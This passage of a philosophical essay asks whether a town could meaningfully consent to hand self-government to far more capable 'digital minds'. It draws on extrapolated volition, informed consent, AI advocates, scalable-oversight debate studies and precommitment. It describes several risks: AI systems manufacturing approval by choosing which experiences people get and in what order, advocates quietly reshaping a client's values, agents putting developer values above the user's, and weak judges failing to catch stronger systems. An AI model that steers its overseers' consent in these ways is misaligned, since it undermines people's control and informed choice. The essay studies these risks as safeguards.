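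Most extrapolations are less certain than Fred's, and Yudkowsky gives three ways they can be weak. Spread is how unpredictable the extrapolated wish is, muddle is how far it contradicts itself, and distance is how hard it would be to explain to the person as they are now. Fred would accept the correction about the boxes at once, so the distance is short. A wish he could accept only after long education is at medium distance, and one he would find incomprehensible is at long distance.

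Yudkowsky proposed several safeguards:

- The AI should act only where many people's extrapolated wishes agree, and should leave options open where they don't.
- It should need much stronger agreement to bring about something specific than to prevent something.
- If people's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, the attempt should fail visibly and safely.
- Programmers may keep an off switch but shouldn't steer the result. A "Last Judge" might look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no.

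To illustrate the preference for warnings, he supposes that our distant future selves will probably attach huge value to cheesecake, for reasons we can't grasp. That might be a good reason to stop people from destroying cheesecakes, but not to make everyone fill their lives with them. Later in the paper he is less sure that this rule belongs in the AI's initial design. If we apply it to the town anyway, a forecast that better-informed residents would regret the transfer should carry a lot of weight, and much more than a forecast that they would welcome it, because the transfer is permanent and partly beyond their understanding.

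The proposal gives the digital minds little authority. Yudkowsky means it as a starting point from which humanity could choose something else, and he says its output would have no moral authority over people who disagreed. His later summary, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, recommends it only to developers who are extremely confident that they can align an AI with a complicated goal. He also thinks that people helping a friend should not extrapolate past the point where the friend would readily agree, partly because people guess badly and are too inclined to meddle. Digital minds might guess well, but they would still have a stake in the answer because they want the town.

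### Two orders of learning

Suppose Nadia hasn't made up her mind about the transfer and asks the digital minds what she would decide if she knew more. They use their model of her to work out how each of two six-month experiences would affect her. In one, she is on a hospital ward where patients die because the town never bought a scanner. In the other, she is on the council, helping two neighbourhoods that dislike each other agree on how to share a river.

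If she starts on the ward, she keeps thinking about the scanner and the waiting patients through the eleven evenings she spends at the council, watching people argue about the river. She concludes that self-government is a luxury and that people die because the town keeps it, so she approves the transfer.

If she starts on the council, she sees both neighbourhoods defend the agreement against outsiders because they made it themselves. She then sees deaths on the ward that the council could have prevented, and starts a campaign to buy a scanner. She rejects the transfer because she doesn't want anyone else to take over fixing the town.

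Both versions of Nadia have the same information. They agree about how many lives the transfer would save and that nobody could reverse it, and neither has reasoned badly. They disagree because the first experience changed what she noticed and cared about during the second.

The order in which a person learns facts would make no difference if she treated them purely as evidence and weighed them perfectly. Suppose she thinks the digital minds are equally likely to keep their promises or break them. One fact triples the odds that they will keep them, and another, independent of it, halves those odds. She ends up at 3 to 2 whichever she learns first, because $3 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{1}{2} \times 3$. But if learning the facts also changes what she cares about, what she ends up caring about may depend on the order.

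Ten experiences can come in 3,628,800 orders. If only 1% of these led Nadia to approve, the digital minds could still choose among 36,288 orders that did, and they could truthfully say of each that she would approve after learning everything on the list. Someone who can predict her answer under each order and chooses the order also chooses her answer, unless every order would lead to the same one.

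Everybody's values depend partly on the experiences they happen to have. As Carlsmith points out, people become attached to their home town but would have become attached to another if they had grown up there. We don't usually think this makes the attachment any less theirs. But nobody normally arranges the order of a person's experiences to get a particular answer from her. When the digital minds choose Nadia's route because it ends in approval, their report is better evidence of what they want than of what she wants.

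### Agreement across many orders

The digital minds could instead choose 1,000 orders at random and report all the results. If Nadia approved in 970 of them, her approval would hardly depend on the order. If she approved in 600 and refused in 400, they shouldn't treat this as a majority vote in favour, because all 1,000 results are equally good predictions of the same woman. In Yudkowsky's terms, her wish has a lot of spread, which is a reason to leave the decision open.

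Even 970 approvals might result from a single overpowering item on the list. Carlsmith describes machines that produce bliss, and supposes that people who spend time in them regularly come to think of bliss as the highest good. If every order includes the machine, nearly every order may end with Nadia wanting to go back to it. The digital minds could repeat the test without the machine, and if approval then collapsed, that would be a warning. But seeing patients die on the ward might have an equally strong effect, and we would hesitate to call that a distortion.

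Carlsmith considers distinguishing insight from mind-hacking by testing whether a method of persuasion would have worked whatever its content. If someone's voice could convince Nadia of anything, we should discount what it convinces her of. He doesn't think this test is enough, since some messages might overpower people because of their content.

Somebody also has to decide which experiences go on the list, how vivid they are and when the learning stops. If the first list gives mixed results, the digital minds could try others until they found one on which the orders agreed. Yudkowsky faces a related problem, because an AI could look for a definition of "want" under which humanity's wishes cohere. He would let the AI vary how far it extrapolates and try asking its questions about people's wishes in two different orders, then have it give up. He would allow programmers about three attempts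 at the whole design, and says that searching for a result they liked would be gerrymandering. A similar limit would make it harder for the digital minds to manufacture agreement in the town, though they might need only one attempt if they could predict which list would work.

### Asking the actual person

The digital minds might reply that Nadia can look at what her better-informed self decided and accept or reject it herself. If she is free to say no, this respects her sovereignty in a way that the simulation alone can't. But then her own acceptance would be what counts as consent, and the simulated decision would only be advice.

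It matters whether she says yes before or after the change. In another of Carlsmith's examples, a novel turns most of its readers into egoists, including some who had thought of themselves as altruists. The novel contains no falsehoods or logical errors. Readers who finish it regard it as a revelation, so we can't use their approval to judge whether it brainwashed them. Enoch likewise finds that later approval doesn't explain the difference between his patients. Even if the Christian Scientist would be perfectly happy about the transfusion afterwards, giving it to her is more troubling than giving it to the man who fears needles.

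Nadia's approval beforehand would be better evidence, since she would be judging by her current values, but the digital minds could still influence it through what they showed her. Suppose (these figures are also invented) that a randomly chosen route to approval would persuade 30% of the town's 10,000 adults to accept the result, while the most persuasive route for each person would persuade 85%. By choosing each adult's route separately, the digital minds would raise the number who ratify from 3,000 to 8,500 without lying or hiding any fact on the list. They could also produce the ratification they wanted by leaving the informed Nadia alone and changing the actual one, for instance by spending a year making her more inclined to defer to her informed self.

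Yudkowsky's Last Judge avoids part of this problem, because a judge who can only answer yes or no has little power to steer the outcome. But someone has to show the judge the outcome, and if they could predict the judge's reaction, they could prepare an outcome that would pass. Requiring people to approve every change in advance also has the opposite danger, because it would sometimes protect values that they would be right to abandon. Yudkowsky asks whether the past should have a veto over the future, and imagines Americans of 1800 looking at the America of 2000. Many would be horrified by interracial marriage.

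Nadia could decide better if she saw the routes that end in refusal as well as those that end in approval, and if the digital minds didn't help select them. She might then discover that her answer depends on whether she starts on the ward or on the council. Consulting a third version of herself wouldn't show her which of those two versions judged better, because the third would also have learned things in some order. Carlsmith concludes that hypothetical selves can't tell a person what to value unless she chooses to let them. Nadia could side with either version, or decide that she shouldn't make a permanent choice while her answer depends on which job she imagines doing first.

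## Informed consent and advocates when the offer cannot be understood

Nadia's two imagined selves disagreed, but both understood the options, because hospital wards and council meetings are familiar. The digital minds' offer might also include things that no amount of experience would let her understand. For example, they might use their control of the town's energy in ways they can describe to humans only by loose comparison. Nadia could still say yes, but whether that would be consent depends on how much a person must understand to authorise something, and on whether someone else can do part of the understanding for her.

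### What patients have to understand

Informed consent became the rule in medicine during the twentieth century. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it replaced an ethos in which patients trusted doctors to know best. Faden and Beauchamp (1986) distinguish two senses of the term. In the first, a patient gives informed consent when she intentionally authorises a treatment, with substantial understanding and without others substantially controlling her. In the second, she gives it when she does whatever the hospital's rules require. A patient who signs a form without reading it may satisfy the rules, and may have decided to trust her surgeon, but she hasn't autonomously authorised the operation.

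Substantial understanding is less than complete understanding, but for Faden and Beauchamp, a patient must understand that she is authorising something as well as what she is authorising. A patient who thinks the form only records that a doctor spoke to him has not authorised anything, even if he understands the medical facts.

Hospitals often fall short of this standard. Many volunteers in clinical trials believe that a doctor chose the best treatment for them, even though they have usually signed a form explaining that treatments are assigned by chance. Another hour of explanation could correct most of these mistakes, but people might never understand part of the digital minds' offer, however long someone spent explaining it.

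Understanding may not protect people either. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues, 2025) argues that people who know exactly what a social robot is may still be unable to resist its influence, just as people grow attached to film characters they know are fictional. It cites one robot that got people to help it for nearly 30% longer by using a script suited to their cultural background, and another that persuaded people to pour orange juice over a plant. Such experiments show that robots can influence people, but they don't show whether a warning would have helped.

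### Waiving a particular protection

Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill proposed a less demanding account in *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics* (2007). In their view, a person who consents waives particular protections in a limited way and keeps the rest. A patient may waive the usual rule against cutting into her for one operation, but the surgeon still may not remove a second organ or read her letters. Manson and O'Neill point out that consent can never be fully specific, because any operation can be described in more detail. The patient needs accurate information that she can understand and that is relevant to what she is waiving.

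On this account, people can consent to dealings with someone they don't understand. Suppose the digital minds ask to run the town's power station for one year at the present price. Nadia needn't understand how they would run it, because she knows what she is giving up and can check her bills. The permanent transfer is a much harder waiver to understand. Residents would give up the power to vote out their lawmakers. To know what that protection is worth, they would need some idea of what the digital minds might do once it was gone.

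People already face a small version of this problem when they let companies use their data. In *Can AI be Consentful?*, Pistilli and Trevelin (2025) describe a voice actor who agrees to make recordings for audiobooks. A model trained on those recordings could also make her voice endorse a politician or give financial advice. A better contract could forbid those uses, but not ones that nobody had thought of.

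Pistilli and Trevelin also describe an "autonomy trap", in which consenting now leaves people with fewer choices later. Someone who shares her financial history, for example, helps build systems that may later deny her credit or housing. Digital minds could set a similar trap without meaning to. To explain the transfer at a level that suits Nadia, they would need to study how she thinks, and what they learned would also help them predict her answer to their next offer.

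### Vampires and ants

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul asks readers to imagine that they could become vampires. Their friends have already done it, love it, and say that no human can understand what it is like. Paul uses the case to discuss experiences that teach people something they couldn't have learned any other way and change what they care about. Having a first child may be a real example. People can't imagine life after such an experience well enough to judge how good it would be for them, so Paul thinks they should ask instead whether they want to discover what it is like and who they would become.

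Someone considering a new city can reasonably ask people who live there instead of trying to imagine the new life. But the friends may love being vampires only because becoming vampires changed their tastes, and the testimony of residents who have lived under the transfer for five years would have the same problem. Paul also thinks that people who decided only by surveys would leave their own point of view out of a very personal choice.

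Paul's readers at least have the concept of a vampire, but Conitzer argues in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* that a superintelligent AI would probably have options that humans don't even have concepts for. No human could give an example of such an option, so he imagines humans who serve ants and write memoirs about it.

In one memoir, the humans may help the ants only by informing them. They can tell the ants where food and predators are, but they can't explain infectious disease, so the ants are helpless against a fungus. In another, the humans may act, but only in ways that ants would recognise. They steer infected ants away from the nest, but they may not use an antifungal, and many colonies collapse. A third memoir describes a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences, which has given up talking to the ants and tries to infer what they would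 want. It decides that some of them would probably like to travel at close to the speed of light to watch other colonies develop. Conitzer doubts that there is any fact about this, because ants that understood space travel would have to be very different from real ants.

The first two memoirs are a serious objection to insisting that people understand everything done on their behalf, since that rule would have doomed the colonies. Conitzer thinks it possible that people, who unlike ants have language and science, could catch up with enough help, but he sees no grounds for confidence in this. He notes that a century after physicists developed quantum theory, they don't seem to have made much progress towards an intuitive understanding of it. But they use the theory very successfully anyway, so people may be able to decide some things well without being able to picture them. Nadia also has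 an advantage over the ants, because somebody can tell her that part of the offer is beyond her, and she can refuse for that reason.

### What a summary can leave out

A summary is good enough for consent, roughly, if adding the missing detail would not change the answer to any question the person cares about. A surgeon can tell a patient that she won't be able to have children after an operation without explaining the biology, because the explanation would not make that statement misleading. The digital minds could briefly tell Nadia whether the town could cancel the deal, who would settle disputes, and what would happen if the town refused. They could also estimate the chance that she would lose her home. These answers could be true and sufficient even if the arrangement itself were too complicated for her to understand.

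"The transfer would be good for you overall" is a judgment about the deal rather than a shorter description of it. Someone has already weighed the clinics against self-government, and Nadia might weigh them differently. Comparisons are risky too. If the digital minds tell her that part of the deal is like a pension, she will draw many conclusions from what she knows about pensions, some of them false, without knowing which.

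Benefits and harms are hardest to summarise for Nadia when she has no concept of them. The digital minds might truthfully warn her of a 5% chance of something bad that no human has a word for. She can understand the percentage, but she can't compare the harm with living without a doctor.

### From choosing an advocate to deciding

People who can't understand a contract often hire a lawyer. Nadia could ask an AI system to study the offer for her. Even if this advocate were honest, Nadia could lose some control at every stage.

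Nadia can't directly test how well a system would analyse the transfer, so she has to choose one by its reputation, its record on easier contracts, or a recommendation, which might come from the digital minds.

**Instructing.** Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) shows what brief instructions can achieve. In December 2025, the company's AI system Claude interviewed 69 employees, for less than ten minutes each, about things they wanted to buy or sell. Claude agents then bargained on their behalf without checking back. They made 186 deals, and people were broadly satisfied, although one man's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. Nadia's instructions would be harder to give, because she would have to tell the advocate how much self-government matters to her compared with lives saved, and her answer may depend on which of the two she has been thinking about.

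To judge for her, the advocate must apply what she told it to matters she has never considered. Where she lacks the concepts to understand them, the advocate must guess what she would want, as the Council does for ants.

If the advocate can explain the whole offer to Nadia, the digital minds presumably could have too, so she needs the advocate more for its loyalty than its intelligence. If it can't, its report will leave the same gap in her understanding as the offer did. The report may then amount to advice to accept once the digital minds have removed clause 14, with reasons she can only partly follow.

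Nadia can accept the advice or reject it. Bioethics Today's *The Idea of a “Standard View” of Informed Consent* discusses several functions of consent, including protecting people's welfare, ensuring that what happens to them fits their values, and letting them authorise it. A good advocate could do a lot for Nadia's welfare and values. But if she approves a deal she can't follow, she knowingly authorises only that the town do what her advocate recommends. This may be enough for a one-year contract to run the power station, which she could let lapse, but it is much less convincing for a permanent transfer of local law. If she could never have a reason to disagree with the advocate, her power to reject the advice would make little practical difference.

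### Bargaining through a weaker agent

An advocate might also negotiate better terms, unless the other side has a better negotiator. *Project Deal* included a secret test of this. In two of its four parallel markets, Anthropic randomly gave some people Claude Opus 4.5, then its most capable model, and others the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus earned $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. These differences were fairly large given the median price of $12. In one case, Haiku sold a broken bicycle for $38, and Opus sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $65.

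The people with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, Opus's deals had an average rating of 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku had got them. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect. The stakes were low, because these were colleagues trading household objects with money the company had given them. But people who can't tell that they got a bad price for a bicycle seem unlikely to notice one for a town.

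Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had AI agents negotiate prices for electronics, vehicles and houses. When both sides used the same strong model, the buyer got about 6% off the retail price. Compared with that discounted price, a weaker buyer paid the strong seller 1% to 2% more, and a weaker seller got 7% to 14% less from the strong buyer. Qwen2.5-7B, one of the smaller models, accepted deals above its user's budget in about 12% of cases. Many buyers told the seller their budget, although their instructions discouraged it, and some then paid more than the retail price. Likewise, an advocate that revealed the town would settle for 10 could expect an offer of 12.

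Those models are now old, and their successors probably make fewer such mistakes. But both sides will use newer models, and the side with the weaker model loses money because of the difference between them. *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) also links exploitative patterns in bargaining to biases that persist in more advanced models.

Better agents can make both sides richer. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) tested nine models on supply contracts and found that the most capable group achieved 98.9% of the greatest possible joint gain, compared with 91.0% for the least capable. Capability explained about two-thirds of the variation in efficiency. This is a reason to want good agents on both sides, but efficiency measures only the size of the total gain, so a deal that gives the town 2 and the digital minds 999,988 can be perfectly efficient.

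### Whom the advocate serves

The law requires lawyers and doctors, as fiduciaries, to act in their clients' and patients' interests. In 2016 the legal scholar Jack Balkin proposed treating online companies that hold people's data as "information fiduciaries". Users depend on these companies much as patients depend on doctors, reveal a lot to them and can't see what they do with the information. Balkin would therefore impose duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty on the companies.

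Lina Khan and David Pozen criticised the idea in 2019, arguing that company directors already owe loyalty to shareholders, whose interests often conflict with users' interests when the company makes its money from targeted advertising. A doctor, by contrast, doesn't normally earn more by keeping patients hooked. They also worried that vague new duties would distract from stronger measures, such as restricting the business model or breaking companies up. Balkin replied that companies must obey the law before they serve their shareholders, so the law could require them to put users first. That answers the objection about conflicting duties, but a company that profits from disloyalty would still have a motive to evade the rules.

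The digital minds want the town, so they would be poor fiduciaries for it. A fiduciary's duty would also be difficult to enforce. When a patient sues a doctor, other doctors can tell the court whether the treatment was reasonable. If a digital mind betrayed Nadia in a way that humans couldn't follow, the only competent witnesses might be other digital minds.

In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) expect that, by default, the big online platforms will supply most AI agents and design them to serve the platforms. They propose "agent advocates" that people control themselves, running on a person's own hardware or in an encrypted private cloud. This would require public access to computing power and independent models, open technical standards, and rules to stop platforms from blocking these agents.

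Owning an advocate may not guarantee its loyalty. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) considers a shopping agent that picks a seller because the seller is committed to ending animal cruelty, which the agent was trained to value. In that case, the developer has put its own idea of harmlessness ahead of the user's wishes. Nadia's advocate might likewise have been trained to value democracy over medicine, or the reverse, and she might never find out. If most residents used the same advocate, its developer's preferences could decide the town's vote.

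Even an advocate that shares Nadia's values can change them. Kapoor and colleagues warn that platform agents that browse the internet for people would control what those people see and how they see it, and would very probably reshape their beliefs and desires over time. The warning is about disloyal agents, but a loyal agent also has to leave things out. If Nadia's advocate cuts every proposal down to three points for ten years, and local politics is never one of them, she may stop caring about local politics, though neither of them intended it. Training an advocate to keep its client satisfied would make the problem worse, because the advocate could succeed by making her easier to satisfy.

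She could partly protect herself by reading a few original documents each month and occasionally hiring a different advocate. But changing advocates would be a nuisance. Kapoor and colleagues expect people to find it hard to leave a general-purpose agent that has learned about them for years, because a new one would serve them less well.

### Whether a weaker judge can catch a stronger one

Even a loyal advocate could pass on manipulative arguments in good faith if it is much less capable than the digital minds, because spotting such an argument probably takes about as much skill as constructing one. The advocate could refuse to show Nadia anything likely to change her mind, but then she would miss the good arguments too.

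Researchers have studied a similar problem called scalable oversight, the supervision of AI systems more capable than their supervisors. One method is debate, in which two strong systems argue for opposite answers in front of a weaker judge. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran experiments with 507 people on ten unfamiliar scientific topics. People chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI adviser argued for one assigned answer, accuracy did not improve, going from 51.3% to 48.8%.

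This favours giving Nadia two opposed advisers over one. But human judges who had read a debate were still wrong more than 40% of the time on two-choice questions, where guessing would be wrong half the time. Combining judges' answers by weighted voting raised accuracy to 65.3%. Debate helped AI judges much less reliably. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that fall could be due to chance. If Nadia delegated the judging to a weaker AI, she might lose the benefit that debate has for people.

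Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when a critic helps an AI judge. One model answered a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged the answer. The critic helped in three of five groupings of models, mainly by stopping the judge from accepting wrong answers. In those three, the critic was clearly better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic had no such advantage, and the judge tended to summarise its objections rather than check them. A single independent critique worked about as well as a longer exchange.

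Nadia could apply this fairly easily by asking a second system to criticise her advocate's report and then checking some of the criticisms herself. But Elasky and colleagues chose problems whose answers a computer can verify, and no similar check can verify whether a town should give up its laws. They treat the extension to other subjects as an open hypothesis.

Opposed advisers may not be the best arrangement for a very weak judge. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compared debate with having advisers work through their disagreement together. It found that the second method raised the weakest AI judges' scores by an average of 6.3%, while stronger judges did slightly better with debate. Nadia might be a very weak judge compared with digital minds. If so, she could find it easier to follow advisers who reach agreement step by step, but she would also struggle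 to notice if they had agreed to mislead her.

She would then want someone to check the advisers, and someone to check that checker. One response is a chain in which a person checks a system slightly more capable than herself, which checks another slightly more capable, until the last can check the digital minds. But a chain of six links that each work 95% of the time, and that fail independently, works about 74% of the time. The links might also get less reliable towards the top. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Engels and others in which every method of oversight succeeded less often as the system being overseen grew stronger.

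The town could also test advocates on contracts with known flaws. Human lawyers might hide a harmful clause in each of 100 mock agreements, and the town would hire only an advocate that found at least 95. This would screen out incompetent advocates and perhaps some disloyal ones, although a clever disloyal advocate might behave well until the real offer. The test would also cover only flaws that human lawyers can invent.

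### Consent that people can take back

If nobody can check the offer thoroughly beforehand, the town could limit what it loses if it turns out to be wrong. *Consent across power differentials* proposes that respecting a weaker party includes leaving them room to change their mind, get their complaints acted on, and notice things they couldn't have anticipated when they agreed. It rejects the picture of consent as a single round of information and agreement followed by action.

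The digital minds might manage the town's land, energy and law for one year at a time. Their authority would lapse unless residents renewed it, and an independent tribunal could suspend particular decisions during the year. Residents wouldn't need to understand the whole arrangement in advance, because they could judge it partly by its effects, such as whether their houses were warm, even if they couldn't follow the energy plan.

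An annual vote works for harms that people can recognise before they become irreversible. The ants in the memoirs could see that their colonies were dying but did not know why, so an annual vote on their human helpers might have removed the only creatures able to find the cause. If a flaw in the energy plan took twelve years to appear, residents would renew the arrangement eleven times before then because the service was excellent.

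Withdrawing consent can also be impossible in practice. European data protection law lets people withdraw consent as easily as they gave it, but Pistilli and Trevelin point out that someone's data still influences a trained model after she withdraws. The digital minds couldn't easily forget what they had learned about Nadia either. To withdraw its consent, the town would need people who still knew how to run a power station and a council, and it would have to pay them every year even though it might never need them.

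The digital minds could influence the renewals too, as the babysitter in *Consent across power differentials* influences what the child asks for. Residents could set the renewal date themselves and ask their own advocates to prepare the case against renewal, which would rule out some of the easier ways to influence them. The essay suggests that the only real solution may be to reduce the difference in power as far as possible and make decisions jointly, but it gives no procedure for this and suggests that the difference probably can't be removed completely.

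A fair annual vote protects self-government only while enough residents still want to govern themselves. If ten comfortable years have left too few who do, residents will keep renewing the arrangement even in fair votes.

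## Binding oneself before one's preferences are changed

Before their preferences change, residents who still want to govern themselves could set the conditions a later vote must meet to count, so that ten years of comfort alone wouldn't settle the matter. This would be a form of precommitment, which Elster contrasted with adaptation.

The usual example comes from the *Odyssey*. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to shipwreck. He has his crew tie him to the mast and block their own ears, and he tells them to ignore him if he begs them to let him go. The plan depends on the crew, who can't hear the song and so keep following his earlier orders.

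### Two uses of a commitment

The economists Robert Strotz and Thomas Schelling wrote about precommitment separately in 1956. Strotz studied people whose preferences reverse as time passes. For example, someone may prefer $110 in seven months to $100 in six, but after six months she takes the $100 rather than wait another month. If she expects this, she can put the money out of her reach.

Schelling was interested in bargaining. A general who burns the bridges behind his army can't retreat, so the enemy has to believe his threat to stand and fight. The general may have no doubts about his own resolve, but he burns the bridges to change what the enemy does.

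Elster developed the idea of self-binding in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). One of his examples is a smoker who tells her friends she is quitting, so that a relapse will embarrass her. He also thought electorates could bind themselves, but in 2000 he partly withdrew this claim, because people who write constitutions often want to bind others.

Residents of the town could use precommitment both to protect themselves from what they may come to prefer and to make the digital minds expect that five years of free services won't win the town. If the digital minds expect this, they have less reason to shape anyone's preferences.

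But Ulysses wants to be free only while he can hear the song, and afterwards he is glad the crew ignored him. Residents who lose interest in self-government may never want it back, and then it is less clear why anyone should follow their earlier wishes.

### The nobleman and the patient

Derek Parfit described a harder case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A young socialist nobleman in Russia will inherit large estates in several years. He plans to give the land to the peasants, but he knows his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He then makes her promise never to consent, even if he asks her to. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should regard the man who asks as somebody else.

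Suppose in middle age he does ask. Parfit thinks his wife might feel that only the young man could release her from the promise, and that he is no longer there to do it. One could object that the older man is the same person and is entitled to change his mind. He may even have good reasons. For example, he may have seen peasants on a neighbouring estate lose their land to moneylenders. The promise makes no exception for good reasons, because the young man assumed that any change would be corruption.

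Philosophers have argued about a similar conflict in dementia. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Ronald Dworkin discussed Margo, a real woman with Alzheimer's disease who seemed very happy eating peanut butter sandwiches and making simple paintings. He argued that if she had signed a document, while competent, refusing life-saving treatment in that condition, doctors should follow it. He distinguished a person's interest in pleasant experiences from her interest in having her life go well by her own convictions. Margo could no longer form a view about her life as a whole, so Dworkin thought her earlier view still held.

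Rebecca Dresser, a legal scholar, objected that this sacrifices a contented patient to the wishes of someone who may have known little about what dementia would be like. Margo can't revise her plans when she learns more, as a competent person could. Dresser also doubted that most people care as much as Dworkin assumed about giving their lives a coherent shape.

Agnieszka Jaworska argued that Dworkin set too high a standard for autonomy. Someone with dementia may be unable to survey her whole life but still value things, meaning that she would think it a mistake to stop caring about them. Jaworska thinks this gives the patient's present wishes a claim to respect as an exercise of autonomy, even if the patient needs help to act on them.

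The residents will still be competent in year five, unlike the people the three were writing about. Dworkin gives the earlier self authority because the later one can't make the decision, and Jaworska would defer to many later selves with far less capacity than a resident. Neither view supports letting the residents veto today what they will want in year five.

A delay is easier to justify. Suppose a woman about to visit a persuasive religious group asks her sister to keep the deeds to her house until a month after she comes home. If she still wants to give the house away then, she can. The delay prevents the group from getting her decision while she is alone with its members, and she doesn't have to claim that she is wiser now than she will be later.

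### Locking up savings

Some people choose to bind themselves. In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006) studied 1,777 current or former clients of a rural bank in the Philippines. They offered 710 of them, chosen at random, a savings account that paid the ordinary interest rate but blocked withdrawals until a date or balance the client had chosen. Of the 710, 202 (28.4%) opened one. Women who were impatient about money now but patient about money six months away were 15.8 percentage points more likely to open one than other women, perhaps because they recognised this inconsistency in themselves. Among men, the difference was small and could easily have been due to chance.

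After a year, average savings had grown by 411 pesos, or about $8, more in the group assigned to receive the offer than in a control group. The difference was about four-fifths of what clients had in the bank at the start, but it was statistically significant only at the lenient 10% level. A third group got a visit encouraging them to save but no new account. The difference in average savings growth between the offer group and this third group could have been due to chance, although clients in the offer group were 5.6 percentage points more likely to have increased their savings at all.

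The locks had weaknesses. Clients promised not to withdraw money but didn't promise to deposit any, and after a year half the accounts still held only the minimum deposit of 100 pesos. Clients could also withdraw early for a medical emergency, a death in the family or a move away, though nobody did in the first six months. Of the 110 clients whose accounts reached their chosen date within the year, 109 left their money in. That suggests few regretted the restriction, though some may not have got round to withdrawing the money.

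A commitment can also protect people from pressure by others. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Commitment Savings Products in the Philippines* reports that married women with little bargaining power at home spent 1,457 pesos more on things like sewing machines and kitchen appliances when they were offered an account of their own. A woman could tell anyone who asked for the money that she couldn't withdraw it. Residents under pressure to approve the transfer might also find it useful to be able to say that an earlier commitment prevents them.

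These accounts bound only clients who opened them, and most clients declined. A rule for the town would bind everyone, including residents who would rather keep their options open.

### Planning for a mental health crisis

Some patients with bipolar disorder want to bind themselves now to treatment they expect to refuse during their next manic episode. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* describes a document that lets them consent in advance to involuntary admission and treatment, and that they can't revoke during an episode. Dutch law has provided for such directives since 2008, but according to *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, few patients complete one and doctors rarely use one to give compulsory care.

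Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, analysed a British survey of 932 people with bipolar disorder, 77% of whom thought self-binding was a good idea. Of the 463 supporters who explained why, 89% said their thinking becomes distorted when they are unwell. Of the 65 opponents who gave reasons, 40% said their thinking when unwell is valid. Only 5.6% of the people contacted completed the survey, so supporters may be overrepresented.

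The supporters' main reason doesn't apply well to the town, because residents who like the digital minds' clinics won't be ill. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* notes that patients who write such contracts usually mean them to apply when they are probably still legally competent, which makes overruling them harder to justify.

*Self-binding directives in psychiatric practice* (Stephenson, Gieselmann and colleagues, 2023) collects the arguments from 50 articles. Of these, 38 contain the argument that the directives promote patients' autonomy, and 26 contain the argument that they reduce it. Fifteen include doubts about why past wishes should outrank present ones. Some include a comparison of the directives to slavery contracts, which Mill thought void because a person who signs one gives up the liberty that makes signing meaningful.

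Researchers have also tested non-binding plans that record what a patient wants in a crisis. Molyneaux, Turner and colleagues (2019) pooled five randomised trials of such plans in *Crisis-planning interventions for people with psychotic illness or bipolar disorder*. Patients with a plan had a 25% lower risk of compulsory admission, with a plausible range of 7% to 39%. When one trial that had lost track of many patients was excluded, the estimate fell to 22% and the range included no effect. The plans didn't clearly reduce total admissions, so they may have worked by persuading patients to go to hospital voluntarily.

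The largest of the five trials found no effect. Clinicians often didn't make time for a separate planning meeting, so staff wrote almost half the plans during routine reviews, and some patients said that nobody followed their plan in the next crisis. *Effect of Crisis Plans on Admissions and Emergency Visits* (Ruchlewska, Wierdsma and colleagues, 2014) compared two ways of writing a crisis plan. Courts ordered the admission of 10% of patients who had planned with a clinician, 16% of those who had planned with a patient advocate and 26% of those without a plan. The gap between 10% and 16% may be due to chance. If it isn't, a plan might work better when the people who must later respect it helped to write it. For the town, that would mean letting the digital minds help write the rule, which would give them an opportunity to weaken it.

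A later French trial tested help from peer workers, who have had mental illness themselves. Tinland, Loubière and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of Psychiatric Advance Directives Facilitated by Peer Workers on Compulsory Admission*, randomly chose which of 394 people to offer a peer worker's help in writing a directive. Over the next year, 27.0% of those offered help had a compulsory admission, compared with 39.9% of the others. Only 107 of the 196 people offered help completed a directive, and only 29 used one in a crisis, so some of the benefit may have come from talking the plan through or from the peer worker's support.

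*Advance decision-making in mental health* notes that reviewers of the same trials have disagreed about what they show. Planning ahead probably reduces compulsory admissions somewhat, but Molyneaux and colleagues found no trials of legally binding plans, so there is better evidence for planning than for making the plans binding.

### A rule for the town

Residents could adopt a rule before they accept any free services. The one below is an illustration, and the periods in it are guesses.

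| Part of the rule | What it requires | Shaping it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-off date | A majority for the transfer is enough by itself only if residents vote before the free services begin. Any later approval must go through every step below | Changes in preference that the services produce |
| Guardians | Seven people who don't use the services fix the dates of votes and inspect the digital minds' reasons for decisions that affect the town. They can postpone a vote but can't approve the transfer | Offers timed by forecast, and covert influence |
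| Cooling-off period | After a first vote in favour, the free services stop for a year and the town runs its own clinic | Adaptation to having no alternative, and dependence |
| Second vote | Residents vote again after that year, on a day the guardians draw by lot | Persuasion that soon fades |
| Expiry date | Any transfer ends after five years unless the town goes through the steps again. The rule itself ends after 20 | Changes that come after the transfer, and mistakes by the people who wrote the rule |

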